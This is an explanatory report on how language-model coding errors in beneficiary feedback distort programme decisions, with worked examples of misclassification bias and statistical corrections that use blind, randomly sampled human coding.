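# Language models that code beneficiary feedback: errors, bias and their effect on social-sector decisions

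## How feedback from programme users is coded and used

Beneficiary feedback is what the people whom a charity, aid agency or public programme serves say about that programme or about their own needs. It arrives through surveys, interviews, complaint lines, public consultations and conversations with field staff. Some of it consists of ratings on a scale, which organisations can average directly. The rest is free text, which someone must code before it can be counted. Coding means attaching one or more short labels, called codes, to each comment, such as "complaint about food quality" or "question about registration". People used to do all the coding, but organisations now also use large language models, which are programs that are trained on huge amounts of text and follow instructions in ordinary language.

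Social programmes have a particular reason to ask for comments. A business that ignores its customers soon loses sales. Twersky, Buchanan and Threlfall argued in *Listening to Those Who Matter Most, the Beneficiaries* (2013) that charities seldom get this warning, because a third party pays for the service and its users have few alternatives. They cited a survey of foundation heads in which only 27 percent of the responding foundations included beneficiaries' opinions in their assessments.

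### From one comment to a decision

During the Ebola outbreak of 2018 to 2020 in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, Red Cross volunteers wrote down what people told them about the disease and the response to it. *New Mixed Methods Approach for Monitoring Community Perceptions of Ebola* (Earle-Richardson, Erlach and colleagues, 2021) describes each step in getting these comments from people's homes to the officials in charge. One comment it quotes is "Vaccinate the whole population against Ebola disease." At the time, responders were offering the vaccine only to people who had been in contact with a patient, and to those people's contacts.

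Volunteers collected comments like this one by visiting homes in pairs. One talked while the other noted any question, belief, suggestion or thanks related to Ebola. The conversation was usually in Swahili or Kinandé, and the note was in the local language or in French. If several people made the same remark, the volunteer could write it once and add a multiplier. The form went to a field supervisor and then to a data manager, who typed it into a spreadsheet. There a coder chose the code "Expand or modify vaccination program" from a drop-down menu. Staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) checked the code, and disagreements were settled on a weekly call.

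By February 2020 that code held 14,106 of the 315,820 coded comments. Analysts grouped it with suspicions about the vaccine and questions about unfair distribution, which made vaccination the third-largest theme, at 36,093 comments. The leaders of the response received regular summaries. In June 2019 the leaders widened eligibility for the vaccine, and vaccinations in the Beni health zone rose sharply over the summer. Earle-Richardson and colleagues say feedback contributed to that change, but they could not tell what the leaders would have done without it.

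### What goes missing before anyone codes

Some people never give feedback, and this can bias the results. A review cited in *Patient reports of the outcomes of treatment* found that non-response skewed hospital survey results towards the positive, with some evidence that the severity of a patient's illness plays a part. The choice of whom to ask also affects the results. According to *Evaluating Primary Health Care Performance from User Perspective in China*, interviewers who stop the next patient to leave a clinic meet a disproportionate number of patients who had long consultations.

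Other users answer, but say what they think will please the person asking, a tendency called courtesy bias. In the survey behind *Patients' attitudes towards privacy in a Nepalese public hospital*, 99 percent of patients said they were satisfied with their privacy. A junior doctor from the hospital had asked the questions aloud, and the researchers thought that courtesy had probably raised the figure. Twersky and colleagues describe the same tendency among users of charities, who often express gratitude for a poor service because the alternative is no service.

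Comments that people volunteer seem to be more negative than survey answers. Earle-Richardson and colleagues found this when they compared the Ebola comments with surveys from the same areas. An organisation that replaces a questionnaire with a hotline could therefore receive more complaints even if its service hasn't changed.

The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) advises staff to record comments in the speaker's own words and language, because paraphrasing can change their meaning. Its guide, *How to Listen and Respond to Open Community Feedback* (2022), also recommends translating comments only when someone who cannot read the language really needs the raw text. The Ebola notes had often been paraphrased and translated once or sometimes twice before a reviewer saw them, and neither a human nor a machine coder can recover the meaning lost in those steps.

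### Four uses of codes

Organisations put coded comments to four main uses, and a given coding error does different damage in each.

The most familiar use of coded feedback is to rank needs. In Cameroon, Red Cross staff kept hearing requests for water during the COVID-19 epidemic and took them to the national coordinating body. IFRC reports that at-risk communities then got two boreholes and a set of water tanks. A ranking depends on which codes have the highest counts, which may not show how common a need is. For example, the volunteers who collected Ebola feedback took no systematic sample, so the analysts could tell which views came up more often but could not estimate what share of the population held them.

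A second use is to compare groups or sites. Women may raise different concerns from men, or one district may complain more than another. Schools and hospitals have done this longest, mostly with rating scales. By 2012 the standard American survey of hospital patients covered 3,851 hospitals, and insurers were starting to use it in their payment schemes. Decisions based on coded text also depend on the difference between groups, here in the share of comments that raise a given concern, so it matters whether the coder is equally accurate for both groups.

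Evaluators use codes to measure change. Earle-Richardson and colleagues plotted the weekly share of comments on each part of the Ebola response against the number of cases. In Beni, talk of burial teams mutilating bodies or stealing organs fell. By then, the response had introduced body bags with a transparent window to counter rumours that the bags held rocks or banana trunks. The analysts called their exercise exploratory, which was fair because cases, staff and security were all changing at the same time.

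The last use is finding individual cases, for which totals hardly matter. Reports of spoiled food, signs of an outbreak or a threat to security need a response before any general analysis, and an allegation of sexual exploitation should go only to a designated person. The free spreadsheet tool that Earle-Richardson, Nestor and Prue (2025) describe in *Progressive Development of a New Tool for Rapid Thematic Analysis* has a flag for such comments that is independent of the ordinary codes. The flag came out of experience during the Zika epidemic in Puerto Rico, when officials learned from community comments that testing for pregnant women and the distribution of prevention kits were not working, and could act at once.

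### Codes and codebooks

A codebook defines each code in writing and gives the rules for applying it. The sample entry in IFRC's *Feedback Tool 21* (2025) is for "Request for information about cash". It describes the code as covering questions about cash transfers, including who qualifies and when distributions take place. It also gives example comments, the date of the last change, and an exclusion stating that questions about other relief distributions belong under a different code. Exclusions are especially useful because most disputes between coders concern similar codes.

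Coders also need rules for applying the codebook. IFRC's *Feedback Tool 20* (2025) illustrates them with a complaint about canned fish. The coder first splits the text into the smallest units that carry one meaning. "We don't like the canned fish" then gets the code for dissatisfaction with food, but not the code for suggesting other food, because the speaker suggested nothing. If a general and a specific code both fit, the coder uses the specific one. A sentence that complains about both the fish and broken latrines gets two codes. Anything that fits no other code goes under "Other", and if "Other" grows large, the codebook needs a new code. A second person reviews the coding.

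Deductive coding sorts comments into categories from a codebook fixed in advance, while inductive coding draws the categories from the comments themselves. Most organisations mix the two, starting with a template and revising it after reading a few hundred comments. Language models can do either. The guide for nonprofits in Feedback Labs' *Analyze* suggests using them inductively, to cluster open answers into themes and count how often each issue comes up. Deductive coding is easier to check, because a reviewer can compare the model's label with a person's label from the same list.

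### Instructing a model to code

The instruction given to a model, called a prompt, consists largely of the codebook. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) recommends including full definitions of each category, a few examples that a person has already labelled, and plain commands such as "assign one label" rather than vague ones such as "analyse". It also advises a fixed output format, so that the model returns only a code from the list and no one has to interpret its answer.

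For harder judgements, they have the model reason step by step before it gives the label. A model produces its answer piece by piece, each piece depending on the text before it, so reasoning can shape the label only if it comes first; after that, it can only justify the label already given. Many recent models have a setting that makes them reason before answering automatically.

Practitioners differ on how much text to give a model at once. Evaluators writing for the American Evaluation Association (2025) told their model to consider neighbouring passages and to avoid going sentence by sentence or focusing on keywords, which fits poorly with the Red Cross practice of cutting comments into small units. The coding service documented in Rode Kruis' *qfa.api.schemas* gives each code a description, example comments and a mark for sensitive topics, but by default it allows only one code per comment.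 Unless someone raises that limit or splits the text first, the complaint about fish and latrines will be coded under only one of its two topics.

The same model can also label the same comment differently from one run to the next, because its output is partly random. Users can reduce the randomness, and they can run each text several times and keep the most common answer, as Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) did in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, where each model coded every interview seven times.

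### Reliability and validity

Repeated runs improve reliability, which is whether a second coder, or the same coder on another day, gives the same code. Validity is whether the code captures what the speaker meant and what the codebook intended. One coder can repeat the same mistake, and two coders who share a blind spot can agree on a wrong code, which is why Marston and colleagues treat agreement as necessary but not sufficient.

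A small example from Fang and colleagues shows the difference between systematic errors, which lean in one direction, and random errors, which scatter. They asked a model to score, from 0 to 2, how specific students' study goals were. The model scored seven of the first ten conversations higher than the human expert had, and none lower. Its explanations showed that it was giving credit for goals that were measurable and actionable, which are separate qualities from being specific. Running the model seven times and taking the most common score would not have removed a bias like this, but rewriting the instructions removed most of it. Coding more comments averages out random errors but does not reduce systematic ones.

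### Measuring a coder's errors

To measure a model's errors, an organisation needs reference codes, assigned by trained people, to compare with the model's. Suppose 5 of 100 comments report staff misconduct. The model assigns the misconduct code to 2 comments, one of them wrongly.

| | Truly reports misconduct | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model assigns the code | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Model does not assign it | 4 | 94 | 98 |
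| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The model is right on 1 + 94 comments, so its accuracy is 95 percent. The other common measures look at the same table from different sides:

- Prevalence is the share of comments to which the code truly applies: 5 percent.
- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true cases that the model catches: 1 of 5, or 20 percent.
- Specificity is the share of the remaining comments that it rightly leaves alone: 94 of 95, or 99 percent.
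- Precision is the share of the model's assignments that are correct: 1 of 2, or 50 percent.
- The F1 score combines precision and sensitivity into one figure between 0 and 1. It is twice their product divided by their sum, here 2 × 0.5 × 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or 0.29.

The 95 percent accuracy figure is nearly useless for judging this coder, because a program that never assigned the misconduct code would score the same. When a code is rare, almost all of the accuracy comes from comments to which it doesn't apply.

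Krippendorff's alpha, the most common agreement measure in this field, corrects for chance agreement. It equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. The model and the reference differ on 5 of 100 comments, so Dₒ is 0.05. Each supplies 100 labels, and of the 200 in total, 7 are "misconduct" and 193 are not. Dₑ is the chance that two labels drawn from this pool differ, which is 2 × 7 × 193 ÷ (200 × 199), or 0.0679. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.05/0.0679, or about 0.26. By the usual convention, which Marston and colleagues follow, an alpha of 0.80 or above is considered reliable, 0.67 to 0.79 tentative, and anything lower unreliable.

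If a common code truly applies to 50 of the 100 comments, and the model misses 2 of them and wrongly applies it to 3 others, accuracy is again 95 percent, but sensitivity is 96 percent and alpha is 0.90.

The relevant figure depends on how an organisation uses the coding. An organisation ranking needs with the first model would put misconduct at 2 percent of comments, when the true share is 5 percent. If it used the model to find cases for follow-up, it would miss four out of five people who reported misconduct.

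## Theory: how coding errors reach a decision

The model in the misconduct example underestimated the problem's share by more than half. A short formula can predict this kind of distortion from a model's sensitivity and specificity for a code.

### The share that a model finds

Let p be the prevalence of a code, Se the model's sensitivity, Sp its specificity, and q the share of comments that end up with the code. Some of those comments deserve it, and they make up Se × p of the total. The others are false alarms. They make up (1 − Sp) × (1 − p), because 1 − Sp is the false-alarm rate and 1 − p is the share of comments that can produce one. Adding the two gives:

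q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues derive the same equation for medical tests in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (2026). Epidemiologists have used the equation since at least 1978.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 comments say that a staff member asked for a bribe, so p is 2 percent. A model with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 95 percent correctly flags 16 of the 20. It also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 980, which is 49 comments. The model therefore assigns the bribery code to 65 comments, or 6.5 percent, more than three times the true share. Only 16 of the 65, about a quarter, report a request for a bribe.

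Most of this damage comes from false positives, even though the model's specificity is 95 percent and its sensitivity is 80 percent. Raising sensitivity to 90 percent would add two correctly coded comments to the count, while raising specificity to 96 percent would remove about ten false positives. The table shows the same model's results at other levels of prevalence.

| True share | Share the model finds | Flagged comments that are right |
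|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | none |
| 2% | 6.5% | 25% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 64% |
| 20% | 20% | 80% |
| 40% | 35% | 91% |

When 20 percent of comments mention a problem, the model's total is right, because in every 1,000 comments it misses 40 that mention the problem and wrongly counts 40 that don't. The model overcounts problems that are rarer than this and undercounts those that are more common.

Medical testing has the same difficulty with rare conditions. Edwards and colleagues describe 225 pregnant women in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test. Twelve of them, or 5.3 percent, tested positive. The test had a sensitivity of about 94 percent and a specificity of about 97 percent, and correcting for its errors lowered the estimated prevalence to 2.4 percent. This estimate is uncertain because the specificity was estimated from only 32 uninfected people.

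### Equal errors shrink gaps

When a model has the same sensitivity and specificity in two groups, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives:

q₁ − q₂ = (Se + Sp − 1) × (p₁ − p₂)

The factor Se + Sp − 1 is 1 for a perfect coder and smaller for any other, so the measured gap is smaller than the true one. The factor is 0.75 for the model in the table. A factor of zero means the model flags comments at the same rate whether or not the code applies, so its counts give no information about either group.

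*Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) gives an example from a study of the values, such as security or achievement, that party manifestos and news articles appeal to. Suppose a value appears in 14 percent of manifesto sentences and 6 percent of news sentences, and a classifier catches half of the true cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other sentences. It will flag 11.3 percent of manifesto sentences and 7.7 percent of news sentences, so the gap shrinks from 8 points to 3.6. Both kinds of error narrow the gap, because the classifier misses more true cases in the group where the value is more common and wrongly flags more sentences in the group where it is rarer.

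If a model never raises a false alarm and misses the same fraction of cases in each group, the difference between groups shrinks but the ratio stays the same, because both shares fall in proportion. False alarms pull the ratio toward 1 because they add nearly the same amount to each group's share. If the true rates in two districts are 4 and 2 percent, the model in the table would give rates of 8 and 6.5 percent, reducing the ratio from 2 to about 1.2.

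Simulations in *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* show that a small loss of specificity can bias an estimate. With perfect specificity and equal sensitivity in both groups, the estimated odds ratio, which compares the odds of infection with and without the vaccine, was only 1 to 3 percent too high. When specificity fell to 99 percent, it was 8 to 38 percent too high, depending on the scenario, which made the vaccine look less effective than it was.

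### Unequal errors create and reverse gaps

Error rates can differ across groups. One group may speak more indirectly, write shorter comments or have its comments translated, and the model may then miss more of what its members say. This is called differential error, and it can widen or narrow the measured gap between groups.

Suppose a model codes comments from two groups for whether people cannot afford the clinic's fees, and the true share is 20 percent in each group. The model's specificity is 95 percent in both groups, but its sensitivity is 85 percent in group A and 60 percent in group B. It therefore applies the code to 0.85 × 20 + 0.05 × 80 = 21 percent of group A's comments and 0.60 × 20 + 0.05 × 80 = 16 percent of group B's, a five-point gap due entirely to the model's errors.

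Now suppose group B is worse off, with a true share of 25 percent. The model's estimate is 0.60 × 25 + 0.05 × 75, or about 19 percent, which is still below group A's 21. A manager reading these figures would send fee waivers to the wrong group. Group B's true share would have to reach 29 percent for the two groups to look equal.

The problem does not show up in overall accuracy. If the true share is 20 percent in both groups, the model codes 93 percent of group A's comments and 88 percent of group B's correctly, or 90.5 percent overall.

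When two groups have the same true share p, a difference in sensitivity between them produces a false gap equal to that difference times p, here 25 × 0.20 = 5 points. A difference in specificity produces a false gap equal to that difference times 1 − p, the share of comments without the code, so it matters much more than a difference in sensitivity when a code is rare. At a prevalence of 2 percent, the same 25-point difference in sensitivity creates a false gap of only half a point, while a three-point difference in specificity creates one of nearly three points, which is larger than the true share.

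A model can get the overall average right and still misestimate the difference between groups. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives a short proof for two groups of equal size. If a model scores one group too high by δ/2 on average and the other too low by δ/2, its errors average zero over the whole sample, but the estimated difference between the groups is off by δ.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, prove the general version for regression, the standard statistical method for estimating how an outcome varies with characteristics such as group membership or place. When a model's labels are the outcome, each estimated coefficient equals the true one plus the coefficient from regressing the model's errors on the same characteristics. With only two groups, the extra term is the average error in one group minus the average error in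 the other. In the clinic example, the model overstates group A by 1 point and understates group B by 6.25, so the extra term is 7.25 points and a true gap of −5 appears as +2.25.

Ludwig and colleagues conclude that a model's accuracy guarantees nothing about these biases, because accuracy measures the size of the errors and the bias depends on whose feedback the model miscodes. They also prove that a model is safe to use for every possible analysis only if it reproduces the trusted human coding on every text. For any one analysis, the errors need only be unrelated to the characteristics that the analyst is comparing.

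Yeste and Rosso found that this condition failed in their own data, 14,569 sentences with expert labels. For one value, concern for other people's welfare, their classifier wrongly flagged 8.1 percent of manifesto sentences but only 2.8 percent of news sentences. Manifestos really did express that value more often, so the false alarms were more frequent where the value was more common. The extra false alarms in manifestos offset the usual shrinkage, so one of their methods got the differences between manifestos and news about right by luck. A small language model they also tried, Gemma-2-9B, reversed one difference. It found appeals to novelty and excitement more often in the news, while the experts had found them three times as often in manifestos.

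Party manifestos are very unlike messages to complaint lines, so these figures are weak evidence of how large the differences are in beneficiary feedback. Comparisons with expert coders, such as those on testimony from displaced people, are better evidence.

### Misclassification in programme evaluation

Evaluators often compare participants with people outside the programme. If they assign people to the two groups at random, the groups should speak in much the same way at the start, and a model should make the same errors on both groups' feedback. The programme can then change how participants talk, which can make the model's errors differ between the groups.

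Suppose evaluators of a money-management course interview people afterwards and use a language model to code whether they plan their spending in advance. In both the course group and the comparison group, 30 percent do. Participants have learned to say "budget" and "savings goal", so the model identifies 90 percent of the planners among them. Planners in the comparison group talk about putting a little aside in a tin, and the model identifies only 65 percent of them. Some participants also repeat the course's phrases without having changed their habits, so the model wrongly codes 10 percent of the non-planners among them as planners, against 4 percent in the comparison group. The model therefore finds planning among 34 percent of participants and 22 percent of the comparison group, and the evaluation would credit the course with a 12-point effect that doesn't exist.

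Interviewing the same people before and after the course doesn't solve this problem, because their vocabulary changes in between. Human coders can be misled by the same phrases, particularly if they know who took the course. An evaluator can withhold that information, but hiding it from any coder, human or machine, is harder when the interviewees' wording reveals it.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated 10,000 patient records to measure how much such errors matter. In these records, a new antibiotic raised the odds of an adverse reaction, with a true effect of 1.0 on the regression scale, where 0 means no effect. Yang and Wang compared three imaginary coders.

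| Coder's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect (true effect 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Random, on 15% of records | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions among treated patients, 1% among others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions among treated patients, 30% among others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate coder produced the estimate of the drug's safety closest to the truth. An evaluator choosing by accuracy alone would have picked one of the other two coders, and the drug would have looked either safer or more dangerous than it was, depending on which one.

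Yang and Wang also used data from a real trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 American first- and second-graders. The programme taught knowledge and vocabulary in science and social studies, which could plausibly lead to different scoring errors in the treatment and control groups. Scores from trained raters showed an effect of 0.44 on social studies writing. When eight language models scored the same essays with the same rubric, the effect was positive for every model but smaller, between 0.19 and 0.35. Yang and Wang suggest that a model may score essays from the treatment group too low, but they did not test this, and noise in the scores could explain part of the difference.

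Changing the model or prompt between baseline and endline can do the same damage, even if people talk the same way in both rounds. Suppose 15 percent of comments complain about late payments in both rounds. At baseline the model has a sensitivity of 70 percent and a specificity of 98 percent, and codes 12 percent of comments as complaints about late payments. By endline the organisation has moved to a newer model with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 93 percent, which codes 19 percent of comments that way. Complaints seem to have risen by more than half, and staff may start looking for a fault in the payment system.

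Changing model versions can also shift essay scores. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark student essays, including 977 in Portuguese on the 1,000-point scale of Brazil's national school exam. In all five pairs of older and newer versions, the newer one was harsher or more lenient, by as much as 133 points. If a school had switched between the two versions with the largest difference, its scores would have seemed to fall by 133 points even if the students' writing had not changed. Essay scoring is a different task from coding comments, but the mechanism is the same. Fang and colleagues warn that providers of commercial models may change them silently, so a switch can also happen without the user choosing it.

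Organisations can avoid most of this by keeping the original texts and coding both rounds together at the end, with one model and one prompt. They may have to do so anyway, because providers withdraw old models, as one did partway through Sunkavalli's study. Mozer and Miratrix (2023), in *More power to you*, note that human coders can drift too, because they may tire or change their standards over a long project.

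Even when coding errors fall equally on both arms of a trial, they limit the trial to detecting larger effects. Lee, Kross and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records*, calculated this loss for a trial with 2,512 hospital patients. The trial tested whether an emailed guide led doctors to discuss patients' goals of care, as recorded in the medical notes. With perfect coding, it had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 5.4 percentage points. The team had trained BERT, an older and smaller kind of language model, to read the notes with a sensitivity of 82.5 percent and a specificity of 89.2 percent. Using BERT alone raised the difference detectable with the same probability to 7.6 points. The shrinkage factor, 0.825 + 0.892 − 1 = 0.717, explains nearly all of this increase, since 5.4 divided by 0.717 is 7.5.

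Lee and colleagues had people read the passages the model flagged. This removed the false alarms and brought the detectable difference back to 5.7 points. The reading took about 34 hours, compared with an estimated 2,000 or more for a full manual review.

Their calculation assumes equal errors in both arms. That is reasonable at randomisation but may not hold afterwards, because the guide suggested wording that doctors might have used in their notes, where a model could find it more easily. Lee and colleagues warn that a study without randomisation must account for differences in the model's performance by race, gender or other patient characteristics.

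For reasons like these, Mozer and Miratrix advise against using a model's scores alone as a trial's outcome. If people also code a random sample of texts from each arm, the evaluator can estimate the bias and subtract it. In *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026) work out which texts are most useful for people to code.

### Which errors matter for which decision

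Fang and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance how closely a model must agree with human coders, based on how they will use the codes. The formula shows why no single level of agreement is right for every use.

A ranking of needs can be correct even when the estimated shares are far off. If sensitivity and specificity are the same for every code, and add up to more than 1, a need with a higher true share always gets a higher observed share. The model in the table would put needs of 40, 20 and 10 percent in the right order even though two of its three figures are wrong. The order can be wrong when some needs are harder to code than others. Suppose 10 percent of comments describe overcrowded shelter, which people often imply without saying so, and 6 percent ask about registration. If sensitivity is 60 percent and specificity 99 percent for overcrowding, the model assigns that code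 to 6.9 percent of comments. If they are 90 and 95 percent for registration, it assigns that code to 10.1 percent, so the less common concern ranks higher. These errors are less likely to reorder needs whose shares are far apart, but the order of codes within a few points of each other is unreliable.

An organisation that divides its budget in proportion to each need's share of the feedback requires much more accurate figures than one that only funds the top three needs. In the bribery example, a proportional budget would give the problem more than three times the money its true share justifies.

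For comparisons between groups, equal error rates matter more than low ones. A model with a sensitivity of 70 percent in every district will understate the differences between districts but rank them correctly. A model with a sensitivity of 90 percent in some districts and 75 percent in others is more sensitive in every district but can still rank them wrongly. The acceptable difference in error rates depends on the size of the gap that would change a decision. For a code with a prevalence of 20 percent, a five-point difference in sensitivity creates a false gap of one point, which hardly matters to a manager who would act only on a gap of ten points.

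Collecting more comments can make a false gap between groups look real, because significance tests account for chance in which texts were collected but not for the classifier's errors. In the clinic example, with 100 comments from each group, a gap of 21 versus 16 percent would look like chance. With 10,000 from each, the same false gap would be about nine times its standard error, and any significance test would find it significant. This happened in Yeste and Rosso's study, where a method that averaged the classifier's probabilities gave 13 significant differences between manifestos and news, 5 of which were not significant in the expert labels.

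Measuring change requires the model's error rates to stay the same from one period to the next, and even then the model understates improvement. If the true share of comments with a complaint falls from 20 to 10 percent, the share coded by the model in the table falls only from 20 to 12.5 percent. The understatement is severe for rare problems. If a charity eliminated bribery, the model would still code 5 percent of comments as reporting it, down from 6.5 percent, and the board might conclude that the reform had largely failed.

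A change in who comments can also look like a change in the programme. In the clinic example, the true share is 20 percent in both groups. Suppose group B supplies a fifth of the comments one year and three fifths the next, perhaps because the charity has opened a hotline in that group's language. The overall share that the model finds drops from 20 to 18 percent. Fees would seem to be less of a problem because more of the comments now come from the group whose complaints the model tends to miss.

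Finding individual cases is the only use in which errors never cancel. In the table, the model's total was correct at a prevalence of 20 percent only because 40 missed comments balanced 40 false alarms. That is harmless for a count, but if the comments were disclosures of abuse, 40 people would have told the organisation and received no answer.

Suppose 30 of 10,000 comments disclose abuse. A model with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 95 percent catches 24 of them and raises about 500 false alarms. An organisation can tell the model to flag anything doubtful, which might raise sensitivity to 97 percent and lower specificity to 85 percent. Staff would then read about 1,500 flagged comments to find 29 disclosures. At half a minute each, that is about 13 hours' work, which most organisations would think worthwhile. The same setting would be useless for ranking themes by frequency,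 since it would show abuse in 15 percent of comments when the true figure is 0.3 percent.

In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) recommend keeping models out of high-stakes assessments of individuals, such as hiring or clinical diagnosis, or using them only as an advisory signal under strict human oversight. Having staff read every flagged comment meets the second condition, but they would still miss the disclosures that the model failed to flag. Under the first setting, some 9,500 unflagged comments contain 6 such disclosures, and a random check of 500 of those comments would most likely find none.

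## Theory: how a human-coded sample corrects the figures

The formula in the previous section uses the true share of a code to calculate the share that a model finds. An organisation has to do the reverse, because it knows how many comments the model flagged and wants to know how many people really raised the issue. To find out, it can have people code a sample of the same comments and compare their codes with the model's.

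### Why the sample must be random and blind

People who code a few hundred comments learn the model's average error on those comments. They can expect the same average error on the thousands they didn't read only if they chose the sample at random. On average, short comments, translated comments and any other kind the model tends to miscode make up the same share of a random sample as of the full set, even if nobody thought to check for them.

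A convenience sample has no such guarantee. Suppose 5,000 comments consist of 2,000 typed into an online form and 3,000 transcribed from phone calls. The model undercounts a complaint by 1.5 points in the typed comments and by 9 points in the phone calls, so its overall figure is 6 points too low. If staff check only the typed comments because they are easier to read, they will raise the figure by only 1.5 points. Checking all 2,000 typed comments would make that correction more precise but still leave the figure 4.5 points too low.

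The human coders must also work without seeing the model's labels. Suppose that in a sample of 300, the model misses 24 complaints and raises 6 false alarms, so its count is 18 too low, or 6 percentage points. If coders who can see its labels accept half of each kind of error, the measured undercount drops to 3 points. The margin of error also shrinks, because the coders appear to agree with the model more than they really do.

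Staff should not correct the figures using comments on which they tested the prompt. If they rewrote the instructions until the model did well on those comments, it will make fewer errors on them than on others. Fang and colleagues suggest using 10 to 20 percent of the coded texts to develop prompts, 40 to 60 percent to choose between them, and a final 20 to 30 percent to measure the chosen prompt's errors. Only the final part is suitable for correcting the figures. An organisation following this split would need to code at least 1,000 comments to have 300 in that part.

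### One case worked three ways

A charity has 5,000 comments, and its model flags 1,050 of them, or 21 percent, as complaints about waiting times. Staff draw 300 comments at random and code them blind.

| | People flag it | People do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags it | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Model does not | 24 | 216 | 240 |
| Total | 78 | 222 | 300 |

One correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). It solves the previous section's equation for the true share:

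p = (q + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

In the sample, sensitivity is 54 of 78, or 69.2 percent, and specificity is 216 of 222, or 97.3 percent. The estimate is (0.21 + 0.973 − 1) ÷ (0.692 + 0.973 − 1), which is 27.5 percent. The numerator removes the false alarms, and the denominator scales up the rest to account for complaints the model missed.

The margin formula from Edwards and colleagues gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 points either side of the estimate, a range calculated to contain the true share in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. Most of the uncertainty comes from the sensitivity, which was estimated from only 78 comments. The formula assumes that estimates follow a bell curve, and *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* warns that Rogan and Gladen's interval performs poorly for this reason. The bootstrap is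 an alternative that repeats the calculation on many random redraws of the data and bases the interval on the spread of the results.

The difference estimator is simpler. People flagged 78 of the 300 comments in the sample and the model flagged 60, so the model's count is too low by 18 comments, or 6 percentage points. Adding 6 to the model's 21 percent gives 27 percent. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues point out in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) that survey statisticians already used this estimator for averages. The paper extends the idea to medians, regressions and other statistics, without assuming anything about how the model makes its predictions.

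The charity can find the margin by scoring each sampled comment +1 if only the people flagged it, −1 if only the model did, and 0 if they agreed. This gives 24 scores of +1, 6 of −1 and 270 of 0. Their variance is 30/300 − 0.06², or 0.0964, so the margin is 1.96 × √(0.0964 ÷ 300), or 3.5 points. If the charity regards its 5,000 comments as a sample from a larger body of opinion, the formula needs a second term, and the margin becomes 3.7 points.

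The charity could also ignore the model and use only the human codes. People flagged 78 of the 300 comments, so the estimate is 26 percent, with a margin of 1.96 × √(0.26 × 0.74 ÷ 300), or about 5 points. Staff would have to code about 600 comments to bring this margin down to 3.5 points, so using the model's labels roughly halves the coding needed for that margin.

| Method | Estimate | Margin |
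|---|---|---|
| Model's count, uncorrected | 21% | none that is valid |
| Human codes alone | 26% | ±5 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 27.5% | ±5 |
| Difference estimator | 27% | ±3.5 |
| Tuned version, explained below | 26.8% | ±3.4 |

Rogan–Gladen does no better here than the human codes alone because it takes only the error rates from the random sample and ignores that 26 percent of the sample were complaints. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large random samples the difference estimator is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen, unless the model is perfect. They also tried both on real data, using models to judge which of two chatbot answers people preferred, with 41 to 49 human labels for each comparison. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, nearly the whole scale.

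Chen and colleagues get the shortest intervals from a tuned version, which uses the model's labels only as far as they predict the human codes. For a yes-or-no code, this means applying the rates found in the sample to all the comments. Human coders found complaints in 54 of the 60 sampled comments that the model flagged (90 percent) and in 24 of the 240 that it didn't (10 percent). The model flagged 1,050 of all 5,000 comments, so the estimate is 0.9 × 1,050 + 0.1 × 3,950 = 1,340 complaints, or 26.8 percent.

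### Sampling with known probabilities

Staff may prefer to check more of the flagged comments, which contain most of the complaints. Suppose they code 150 flagged and 150 unflagged comments. At the rates above, they would find complaints in 135 of the flagged comments and 15 of the unflagged ones.

If they then treat the 300 as a simple random sample, all three methods give wrong estimates. The human codes alone give 50 percent. People and the model each flagged 150 comments, so the difference estimator leaves the 21 percent unchanged. Sensitivity and specificity both come out at 90 percent, so the Rogan–Gladen estimate is 13.8 percent. Fang and colleagues advise balancing the coded set across categories, which is sensible for judging a prompt but causes this problem when the same set is used to correct a total.

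Staff can easily fix the problem if they know each comment's chance of selection. They chose 150 of the 1,050 flagged comments, so each one represents 7 comments. They also chose 150 of the 3,950 unflagged comments, so each of those represents about 26. The 135 complaints in the flagged sample therefore represent 945 complaints, and the 15 in the unflagged sample represent 395, which add up to 1,340 again.

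Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, built a general method on this principle, called design-based supervised learning. The organisation decides each text's probability of selection, which can differ between texts but can never be zero, and people code the texts selected. A statistical model then learns to predict the human code from the language model's label and anything else on file, such as the district or the length of the comment. So that no text helps to predict its own code, the procedure splits the texts into parts and predicts each part using the others. Every text then receives a corrected outcome:

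corrected outcome = prediction + (human code − prediction) ÷ probability of selection

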